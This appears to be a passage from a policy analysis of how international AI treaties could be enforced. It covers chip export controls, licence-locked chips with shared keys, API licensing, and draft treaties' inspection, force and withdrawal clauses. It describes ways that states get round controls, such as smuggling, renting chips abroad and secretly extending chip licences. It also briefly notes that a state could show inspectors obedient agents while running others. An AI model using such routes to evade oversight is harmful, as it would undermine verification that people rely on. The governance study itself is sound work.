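To get around the reluctance to accuse, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing, power use or chip sales should trigger inspections automatically. This would also leave less room for the political restraint that Kelemen and Pavone found at the European Commission. The main drawback is false alarms. A system that checked 500 data centres every month, with a false alarm in 1% of checks, would raise 60 false alarms a year. If there were one real breach a year and the system had a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm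 in 68 would be genuine. An inspectorate could easily handle 60 extra visits, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But an alarm this unreliable could justify only a question or a visit, because an automatic penalty would nearly always fall on a state that had done nothing wrong.

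## Exclusion from markets, chips and computing power

Even after an inspector firmly establishes a breach, someone still has to penalize the violator. *Exclusion* does this by withholding a benefit that the other parties jointly control, such as access to their markets or to the chips they make. The other parties cut the violator off until it complies, without having to force it to do anything.

For this to work, the benefit has to be scarce, the suppliers have to be few, and they have to agree among themselves. Suppose access is worth B to a state, breaking the agreement is worth G, and the state could replace a share s of the lost access by buying elsewhere or making its own. Exclusion then deters a breach only if

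(1 − s) × B > G

With B = 100 and G = 30, exclusion fails once the state can replace 70% of what it loses, so one large supplier that keeps selling may be enough to defeat it. If G is larger than B, exclusion fails even when every supplier cooperates. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive lead may well believe that G is larger than B.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Besides its compliance procedure for members, the Montreal Protocol bans certain trade with states that stay outside. From 1990, parties could not import the main ozone-depleting gases from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the gases to them either. The parties later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing the gases from non-parties. A non-party that could show it was keeping to the Protocol's limits was exempt.

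By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. South Korea is the usual example of a country that the ban helped to persuade. It exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, and it joined in 1992. But the ban wasn't the only reason countries joined. China and India refused to join until the parties agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and by then chemical companies were selling substitutes.

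The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains why governments believed the threat of a ban. Without one, production of the gases could have moved to countries outside the treaty, so members protected their own industries by imposing it. Similarly, refusing AI chips to a state outside an agreement limits the danger from that state even if it never joins.

The parties also considered banning goods made with the gases but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the gases during manufacture. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell these goods from others.

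### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no treaty or court and relies mainly on two public lists. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them by agreed dates. The blacklist names those with the most serious weaknesses. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asked governments to take countermeasures against the first two, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar too if it doesn't make progress by February 2027.

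Banks impose most of the penalty on a listed country. They check transactions with it more closely, which makes payments slower and more expensive, and some stop doing business there. Côte d'Ivoire was added to FATF's grey list in October 2024. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), it strengthened its supervision of banks, opened up information on who owns companies and prosecuted more cases. FATF sent a team to check the results and removed the country two years after listing it.

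In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed states and significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. A government can pass such laws without applying them much, but the result is still impressive for a body whose recommendations are not binding. An International Monetary Fund working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

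Her explanation depends on the listed state competing for foreign capital. Iran and North Korea have remained outside the system for years, having already lost most of what a listing could take from them. FATF is also gentler with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not blacklisted the country despite Ukraine's requests.

A list of states that break an AI agreement would lack the best feature of FATF's lists, which is that banks avoid the listed countries for their own protection. An illicit transaction can bring a bank a huge fine at home. Chip companies, by contrast, would have an incentive to sell to a listed state, because a state that has just been caught building a forbidden data centre is likely to want many chips, so governments would have to forbid the sales.

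### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, combine elements of these precedents. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, while national regulators would oversee companies. To be certified, a state would need to require a licence to develop powerful models, for example those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and show that it enforces its own rules. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

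The United States already uses access to its market to help enforce international aviation safety standards. The UN's aviation organisation sets the standards but cannot ground airlines. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet them, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country does not.

The proposal includes an optional rule that a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. The rule addresses the problem that each government would usually rather leave the punishing to others. It makes the restrictions apply unless a government acts to lift them, and a government that quietly kept trading would risk losing its own certification. Trager and colleagues concede that this strict version would take more political will to launch and could fall apart if a few of the largest markets left.

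Somebody would still have to revoke a certificate, which is about as awkward as accusing a state of a breach. Certificates that expired every year or two would help, because nobody would have to accuse the state of anything and it would have to earn a renewal.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because a car designed with a forbidden AI model looks like any other car. The same problem defeated the wider ban on goods made with ozone-depleting gases. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a model that a government trained for its army or intelligence services.

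*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests a narrower "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would deny the most advanced AI chips to states that do not take part, but could reconsider once a state complied. This seems easier to carry out because customs officers can recognise a chip.

### Who controls the chips

Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". It is excludable because few companies can make the best chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and Japanese firms make other essential tools. If all five governments supported an embargo, the supplies it cut off would be very hard to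 replace.

The United States and its allies do not always agree on export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly pressed its allies to match its rules. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment or face American controls on foreign goods that contain US technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Existing export-control groups for weapons technology have a milder "no undercut" policy, which keeps a buyer refused by one member from buying from another.

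Some restricted chips also get past export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls depend on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has passed through a third country, but provide no way to check either. US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of restricted hardware has reached Chinese buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

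Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them in a data centre abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals will supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against both routes. The new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), covers anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world. They need a licence if they know that the data centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million in the department's own unit, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company that stayed just below it would need more than a year for a training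 run of 10^25 FLOP. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't split a run between them to stay under the limit unless the link goes unnoticed.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government regards as likely routes for diversion. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). When deciding whether to grant a licence, officials will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the United States. This is close to certifying jurisdictions, except that the United States alone sets the standard and decides who meets it.

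A government can hesitate to exclude a customer for fear of a diplomatic dispute, just as it can hesitate to sue a neighbouring state. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, was under investigation from 2024. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

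### Small states and China

Exclusion should work best against countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which want large data centres, make no advanced chips, and could replace very little of what they lost. The Emirates have also responded to this kind of pressure before, reforming enough to leave FATF's grey list in 2024 after about two years on it.

China is a harder target because it has its own chip industry, although ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the country as still short of computing power compared with the United States. The Institute for Progress estimates that ending every foreign rental of computing power would still leave China with about three quarters of its AI capacity. A long embargo also gives China a reason to build an industry that would make later embargoes ineffective, much as China's limits on rare earths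 led other countries to develop their own supplies.

A threat to withhold chips only works on a state that is receiving them, and the United States already refuses to sell China its best ones. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200, an older Nvidia model, yet by August 2026 Nvidia reported almost no revenue from Chinese data centres (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). To use chips as a penalty in a treaty, Washington would first have to start selling them. That could be a powerful inducement for China to sign, but Scher and Thiergart warn that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later breaks the agreement. Chips already sold would keep working, so a country that had bought 500,000 of them could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours, even if the others then imposed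 an embargo.

The chip suppliers could in principle cut off the United States too, since American companies depend on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. But Taiwan seems very unlikely to do this, because it relies on the United States for its defence.

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls of their own, covering 23 AI technologies. Some exports would be banned, including AI tools that are designed to attack critical infrastructure and meet specified thresholds, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Others would need a licence. ChinaTalk reads the draft as requiring one for the core technology of any large model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks among the world's top ten on some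 measure. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold. Exporters already have to register their exports while the ministries finish the list.

These controls are a weaker means of exclusion than the American ones. Many leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and China cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). China's strongest leverage against the United States is probably still its dominance in producing rare earths.

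### Chips that need a licence to run

Engineers could build the penalty into the chip, so that it can be disabled after it is sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists *offline licensing* among the mechanisms for a "pause button" on AI training. The chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, a short digital message that an authority has signed with a secret key. It can run offline until the licence expires, then stops until it receives another. The paper also lists a cap on calculations, which would make the hardware block oversized training runs.

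Refusing to renew chip licences can stop a training run only if the licences expire before the run ends. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs about three days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If its licences last a month from the start of the run, a government that discovers the run on the first day and refuses to renew them will be almost four weeks too late. If the licences last a day, the chips will stop after about a third of the run.

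*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip would have a second, tamper-resistant processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing or enforce rules on it. This would also ease the problem of missing chips, since chips that a country claimed to have lost could be refused new licences.

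#### What triggers a halt

The chip could automatically stop working when someone tampered with it or tried to run a forbidden job. Political hesitation would not delay enforcement, but many rules are hard to program. As Aarne and Petrie note, whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what people do with the result.

Governments could also stop chips from running by refusing them a licence. A treaty would need to specify when they may do so, because otherwise a government could shut down a rival's industry during a trade dispute. The best grounds are those that inspectors can establish with confidence, such as a refused visit or an undeclared site.

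#### Who holds the keys

If several governments hold keys, the treaty has to fix how many signatures a licence needs. The more it needs, the fewer governments it takes to stop the chips:

| Parties | Signatures needed to keep running | Refusals needed for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Ten parties to a treaty can set the number of signatures a chip licence needs so that no single hostile state can shut down another's chips, but a group of states can. No number achieves this when the only parties are the United States and China. If one signature is enough, an accused government can sign its own licences and carry on. If both are needed, each government can halt the other's declared chips whenever it likes.

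That second arrangement might still be stable, since either side could answer a halt with one of its own. But it would be frightening for a government whose army or power grid depended on those chips, because a halt could be the first step in an attack. Aarne and Petrie think a veto might be more acceptable if it covered only chips for AI research and not those that run finished models. They also describe a worse danger, which is that a government that had secretly found a way round the controls could refuse to sign anything and so shut down everybody's chips but its own.

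#### After a false alarm

If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, an unjustified halt of 100,000 chips would waste $4.8 million a day, before counting the losses of customers who depended on them. As a technical safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic set of permissions that no government could revoke, so that small groups of chips and already approved models would keep working, though they expect this to be very hard to build in early versions. They also consider letting a single government extend an old licence during a disagreement, but then an accused government could secretly extend its own.

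The treaty would have to cover the rest. A halt could end automatically after, say, ten days unless a panel confirmed the breach, and a government that requested a halt without good evidence could owe compensation. Neither rule would be much use if the keyholder refused to sign again, so the panel would need its own emergency key. The two great powers would then be trusting a common body with considerable authority over their AI industries.

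#### How mature the technology is

Nothing this ambitious exists yet. The closest system in wide use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which helps data-centre operators prove which chips they have and where those chips are. Nvidia has used delays in network signals to estimate a chip's position. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to install the system, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The software runs on the customer's servers and cannot switch a chip off remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

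Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs could resist a determined state. They recommend random tests of finished chips, but if one chip in a thousand were tested, a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips would have a 37% chance of escaping detection. Chips without the controls would also stay in use for years, and a state with its own factories could gradually go back to making them.

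Trust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about whether location checks could give the United States a back door into secure systems, and Nvidia says they could not (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). China is unlikely to accept chips that the United States could switch off. Aarne and Petrie propose putting two security processors in each chip, one from each side, and locking the chip if they disagree. Both sides would still have to trust the casing around the processors.

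### The payoffs of a hardware-backed agreement

Aarne and Petrie also ask whether a state would still want to break an agreement backed by such hardware. In their model two blocs either comply or race. Complying is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth W, and losing is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability c, which is also worth 0 to both. If the bloc that breaks the agreement first wins with probability p, it does better to comply when

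W × (1 − c) × p < 1

They consider W = 1.5 and c = 10% reasonable, which means that a bloc will comply unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning. The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Compliance is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

A bloc that moves first should have at least an even chance against an equal rival, so no agreement holds in the last row. With c at 10%, that happens once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as complying. Aarne and Petrie's choice of 1.5 therefore does a lot of the work, and it rests on a judgment that governments care more about keeping their position than about gaining a better one. (The paper also says that compliance is always better if c exceeds 1/W. Its own formula gives 1 −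 1/W, so at W = 1.5 a one-in-three risk is enough, where the paper would require two in three.)

In the model, losing to a rival is no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and makes compliance look somewhat more attractive than it should. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% would fall to 68%.

Their comparison of two designs is more useful than the exact figures. In the first, the chips only prove how they have been used, and governments respond to breaches themselves. In the second, the chips enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie think the first would probably be more stable. If the chips only report, a state that discovers cheating can start racing at once, which keeps p close to 50%. If they enforce, a state that finds a way round the controls has a head start, because its rival's chips are still restricted. The drawback of the reporting design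 is that when it fails, both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a very fast race.

### Licensing access to models

Two other proposals act on finished AI systems instead of chips. The Hungarian legal scholar Judit Bayer wants to control the interfaces (APIs) through which other software uses a model. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025), she argues that international bodies are effective only when they control a bottleneck, and that AI needs an artificial one. Providers of powerful models would list their interfaces in a central register and sign a contract with an international organisation, and users who broke its rules would lose their access keys. A later version, *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, adds a dedicated internet domain, .aiapi, to show users that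 an interface is licensed.

Access can disappear quickly. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, which is likely to convince allies that they need a supplier of their own.

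The main objection to Bayer's scheme is that the most worrying models may have no public interface. She acknowledges that the scheme could miss closed systems and unregistered interfaces. For example, if a government trained a forbidden model for its own intelligence service, there would be no key to revoke.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. States would agree on the text and use only agents built to obey it. If agents did most of the work in a laboratory, their refusal to help with a forbidden training run would be an obstacle even if nobody had detected the attempt. The paper makes its case conditional on solving several technical, legal and political problems. The hardest is probably that each state chooses which agents it runs. It could show inspectors the obedient ones and give the forbidden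 work to others, unless somebody could check what was running on its chips.

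## How draft AI treaties divide enforcement among states and common bodies

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the draft treaties that would limit AI training. The drafts are still worth examining because writing a clause requires settling questions that a general proposal can leave open, such as whose votes are needed to inspect a suspected site. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

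They admit that the political will for this does not yet exist, and propose starting with joint declarations and secure channels between American and Chinese officials, with binding limits to follow later. The two governments have already agreed on one such channel.

### The Council and the technical body

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the earlier examples. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, took about four and five times the draft's limit, respectively. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete a run at the limit, so a cheater needs either a large hidden site or many small ones working together.

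An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, which may admit others later. The Council approves inspections, sets policy and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors data centres and decides which research is too dangerous to allow. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council's members fund the organisation, and either of them can veto the technical body's decisions.

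For most of the world, this Council would be a supranational authority. It could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent and order any of them it found in breach to give up its chips. The United States and China could each block any amendment, and any such order against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both countries, and that this one can adapt faster if few governments must approve changes. Both points are reasonable, but the other parties would be signing a treaty that two foreign governments could rewrite.

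Each government would police its own companies and researchers, and would need a national agency with the power to punish prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number. Parties would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers, and retaliating against one would breach the agreement.

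### A suspected site in a third country

Suppose American analysts notice that a closed aluminium smelter is still drawing several megawatts of electricity. It is in a country that has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Council. The analysts suspect that the building holds 5,000 H100s, which would be a breach whatever the chips were doing, because nobody has declared them. Articles X to XII of the draft provide for these steps:

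| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the host country, the Council and the head of the technical body | Any party | None |
| Acknowledge the notice | Host country | 36 hours |
| Explain the site | Host country | 5 days |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | None |
| Let the inspectors in | Host country | 24 hours after approval |
| Decide whether there was a breach | Council | None |
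| Impose sanctions | Individual states, with or without a call from the Council | None |
| Take "protective actions", which can include force | Any party, alone | None |
| Review the protective actions | Council | None |

At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 5,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just under six days. If the host country took the full five days to explain itself and the Council then approved an inspection at once, inspectors would enter on the sixth day, just after the end of a run that began on the day of the notice. The operators would also have had most of a week after the notice to copy the model and wipe the logs.

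The United States would therefore do better to skip the questions, since Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection and does not say that it must ask for an explanation first. If the Council agreed that day, inspectors could be inside by the next day, much sooner than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 24 hours, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it harder to remove the chips, but a search at the gate would not catch a model sent over the internet.

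The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The inspected country could therefore delay an inspection by rejecting one name after another. The technical body is supposed to prevent this by keeping lists of inspectors the parties have accepted in advance, so those lists would have to be ready before the first serious case.

If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the host give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. The draft sets no deadline for the finding, even though Scher and colleagues hope that the short time limits elsewhere in it will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act alone.

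The procedure could still work fairly well in this case. China would have its own reasons to worry about a secret project in a third country, and few governments could resist the United States and China together.

### The same site in China

If the smelter were in China, China could block a challenge inspection, because one needs consensus on the Council. The United States could do the same on its own territory, and either country could block an inspection of an ally. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused country has no vote on whether an inspection goes ahead.

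A founding member that blocked an inspection by voting against it would not be breaking the treaty, because the duty to admit inspectors begins only when the Council has called for them. The draft would be stronger if it treated such a vote as grounds for suspicion, as judges at the International Court of Justice treated Myanmar's refusal to admit investigators.

Findings of violation appear to have the same weakness. Article XI sets out what the Council may do after it finds a violation, but not how it votes on whether one occurred. The general rule in Article III is that "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members". A lawyer might argue that a finding responds to events and so is not "proactive", but the draft gives no other voting rule for findings. Majority voting would change nothing while the Council has two members, because both would still have to agree.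 If the accused country could not vote, its accuser would decide alone.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this with a larger council of fifteen members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, without their usual veto, and the parties elect the other ten. A majority can approve an inspection or find a breach. With all fifteen voting, the United States would need seven other votes to inspect the smelter, and China alone could not block the inspection. But this version is harder to sign, because each of the two governments would have to accept that a group of smaller countries could send inspectors into its most secret facilities.

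Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States can still monitor China if China blocks an inspection. Each founding member runs its own verification programme and receives everything the technical body learns. Both promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. At declared sites, the veto helps enforcement, because a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can't start until on-site inspectors from both countries have approved it in writing. Each country can therefore stop the other's declared runs but can't force an inspection of its undeclared sites, where cheating is more likely.

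The draft limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each country. It would work better if each founding member could use five of those twenty without the Council's approval, because neither could then count on its veto to protect a hidden site.

### Protective actions without a ruling

Article XII lets a party act alone, without waiting for the Council, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The party may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must limit harm to civilians. It may not annex territory or try to change the target country's government. The other parties promise not to retaliate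 against "measured" protective actions. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. They think it is better to state openly when force is acceptable, because the threat then deters more and is harder for governments to abuse. They have a point, since a treaty that did not mention force would not stop the United States from attacking a Chinese data centre it believed was about to produce a superintelligence.

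But this argument supports limiting force, and the draft does little to enforce its limits against the countries most likely to use force. If the United States bombed the smelter in China, the Council could condemn the attack only if the United States agreed. In the fifteen-member version, a majority could condemn it. It is also implausible that China would treat an air strike on its territory as "measured" and do nothing in return.

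The consensus rule also makes the use of force more likely. If China blocks an inspection, the United States will still suspect a violation but have no neutral report to confirm or rule it out. It can drop the matter, impose sanctions that may take years to work, or attack based on its own intelligence. A government that sincerely believed superintelligence could kill everyone would find it hard to choose either of the first two, so the draft comes closest to permitting war when the evidence is weakest.

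The threshold for protective actions is also low. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could formally justify such actions, although many existing models were trained with more compute. Actions must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a company over such a run, but each government would judge this for itself, at least until the review.

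### Whether the law would allow it

Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against AI projects. Under current law, training a model is not an armed attack, and two governments cannot change the Charter by agreeing to reinterpret it. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. The book's version has the same clause, and its annotations admit that the drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

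The case for protective actions is strongest against a country that has joined the agreement, since it has accepted them in advance. But it is doubtful whether a state can agree beforehand to an attack on itself, and such clauses have a bad history. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to "take action" to preserve the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty permitted force.

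The clause has no legal force against a country that has not joined, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never accepted it. The parties may refuse to sell that country chips, but if they bombed its data centre, the country would probably have a much clearer right of self-defence than the attackers had.

Scher and colleagues list precedents, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These show that governments will use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that doing so is legal. The list also includes UN sanctions on Iran, which had a clear legal basis because the Security Council adopted them.

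The Security Council is a better way to reach countries outside an AI agreement. It can bind every UN member, and if the United States and China both wanted a resolution, only Russia, France or Britain could veto it. The draft mentions the Council only as something to try before acting alone. The treaty's founding members could instead ask for a resolution when the treaty takes effect, to have a lawful basis for sanctions before the first crisis.

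### How other proposals divide the work

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves nearly all enforcement to states. Each party bans training above 10^24 FLOP on its territory, reports where its large stocks of advanced chips are, and tells the UN Security Council about anyone it suspects of building dangerous AI. The parties promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency later. Until then, no one is responsible for deciding whether a state has broken the treaty, and governments settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The United States and China could each veto any action by the Security Council.

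Miotti's draft, unlike the longer text, requires each government to regularly test its ability to halt a forbidden training run and to withdraw access to a dangerous model. This duty is useful because the first step in most cases would be to ask a government to stop one of its own companies, and a government that had never practised might not be able to do so within days.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would allow large training runs, but national AI safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold during its development. The institutes would set the threshold, and if they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the work. Because the institutes would test models at regular intervals, they could open a case without one government having to accuse another. This avoids much of the reluctance that has kept states from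 using the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections.

Because the institutes are national, each may be able to run the most thorough tests only on models from its own country. These tests require access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearance. In that case, the American institute would examine American models, and its counterparts abroad would have to trust the results. Scholefield and colleagues also leave states with the ultimate responsibility for pausing development. They specify who decides that a model is too dangerous, but not who decides that a government has wrongly let its development continue, or what happens next.

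In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A, a story about how the United States and China might cooperate up to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, explains the main mechanism. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep building better models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise together.

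Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing capacity they have built since it began, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

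Under this arrangement, each side judges the other and can carry out the penalty at once, without a vote or finding that someone could block. But a false accusation would be as destructive as a true one, and a penalty this large is hard to use against a small breach. Placing data centres abroad would also give Mongolia and Canada some control over them, which neither great power would readily accept.

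Plan A also treats hidden chips differently than Scher and colleagues do. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had a million, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. That is a serious gap under a strict ban, and Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Under Plan A, lawful projects keep improving, so a secret project has to overtake them rather than just pass a fixed limit. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. This approach makes enforcement easier, but it requires allowing AI to become much more powerful in the meantime.

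| Proposal | Who can open a case | Who decides | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Any party | United States and China, by consensus | States, together or alone |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Any party | Majority of a fifteen-member council | States, together or alone |
| Miotti | Any party, by reporting to the UN Security Council | Nobody, until the parties create an agency | Each state at home; possibly the Security Council |
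| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | The institutes, on whether a model is too dangerous | The state where the developer is |
| Plan A | United States or China | Each for itself | Each, by disabling or destroying the other's new chips |

Countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea get little say in most of these plans. In Plan A they are observers with almost no vote, who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. In Scher and colleagues' draft they can raise concerns and request inspections, and the Council may invite them to its debates, but they cannot vote unless the Council admits them as members. The draft suggests admitting states with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, whose machines make the most advanced chips, could reasonably ask for a seat before agreeing to enforce anything.

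The value of that seat would depend on the voting rule. Under consensus, the Netherlands would add a third veto and make action even harder. If the Council decided by majority, the Netherlands would have the deciding vote whenever the United States and China disagreed, and the Council could make a finding against either country without its consent. Neither great power would like this, but they might find one trusted third country easier to accept than a council of fifteen.

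### Leaving the treaty

A government that expects to lose a case can also withdraw. Article XV of Scher and colleagues' draft allows this if extraordinary events have endangered a country's supreme interests, wording that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must either send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, to places the Council controls, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries may still take protective actions against it.

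Scher and colleagues want to make leaving difficult because one country that quits to race for superintelligence could lead others to follow. The long notice period also gives inspectors time to confirm that the country will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year, but doesn't require a departing country to give up its rockets.

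A great power probably would not obey this clause. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will not want to begin by exporting its best chips. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. For the United States or China, the clause is mainly a warning that leaving may lead to an attack, but for a smaller country with a large AI industry, it is close to a ban on leaving.

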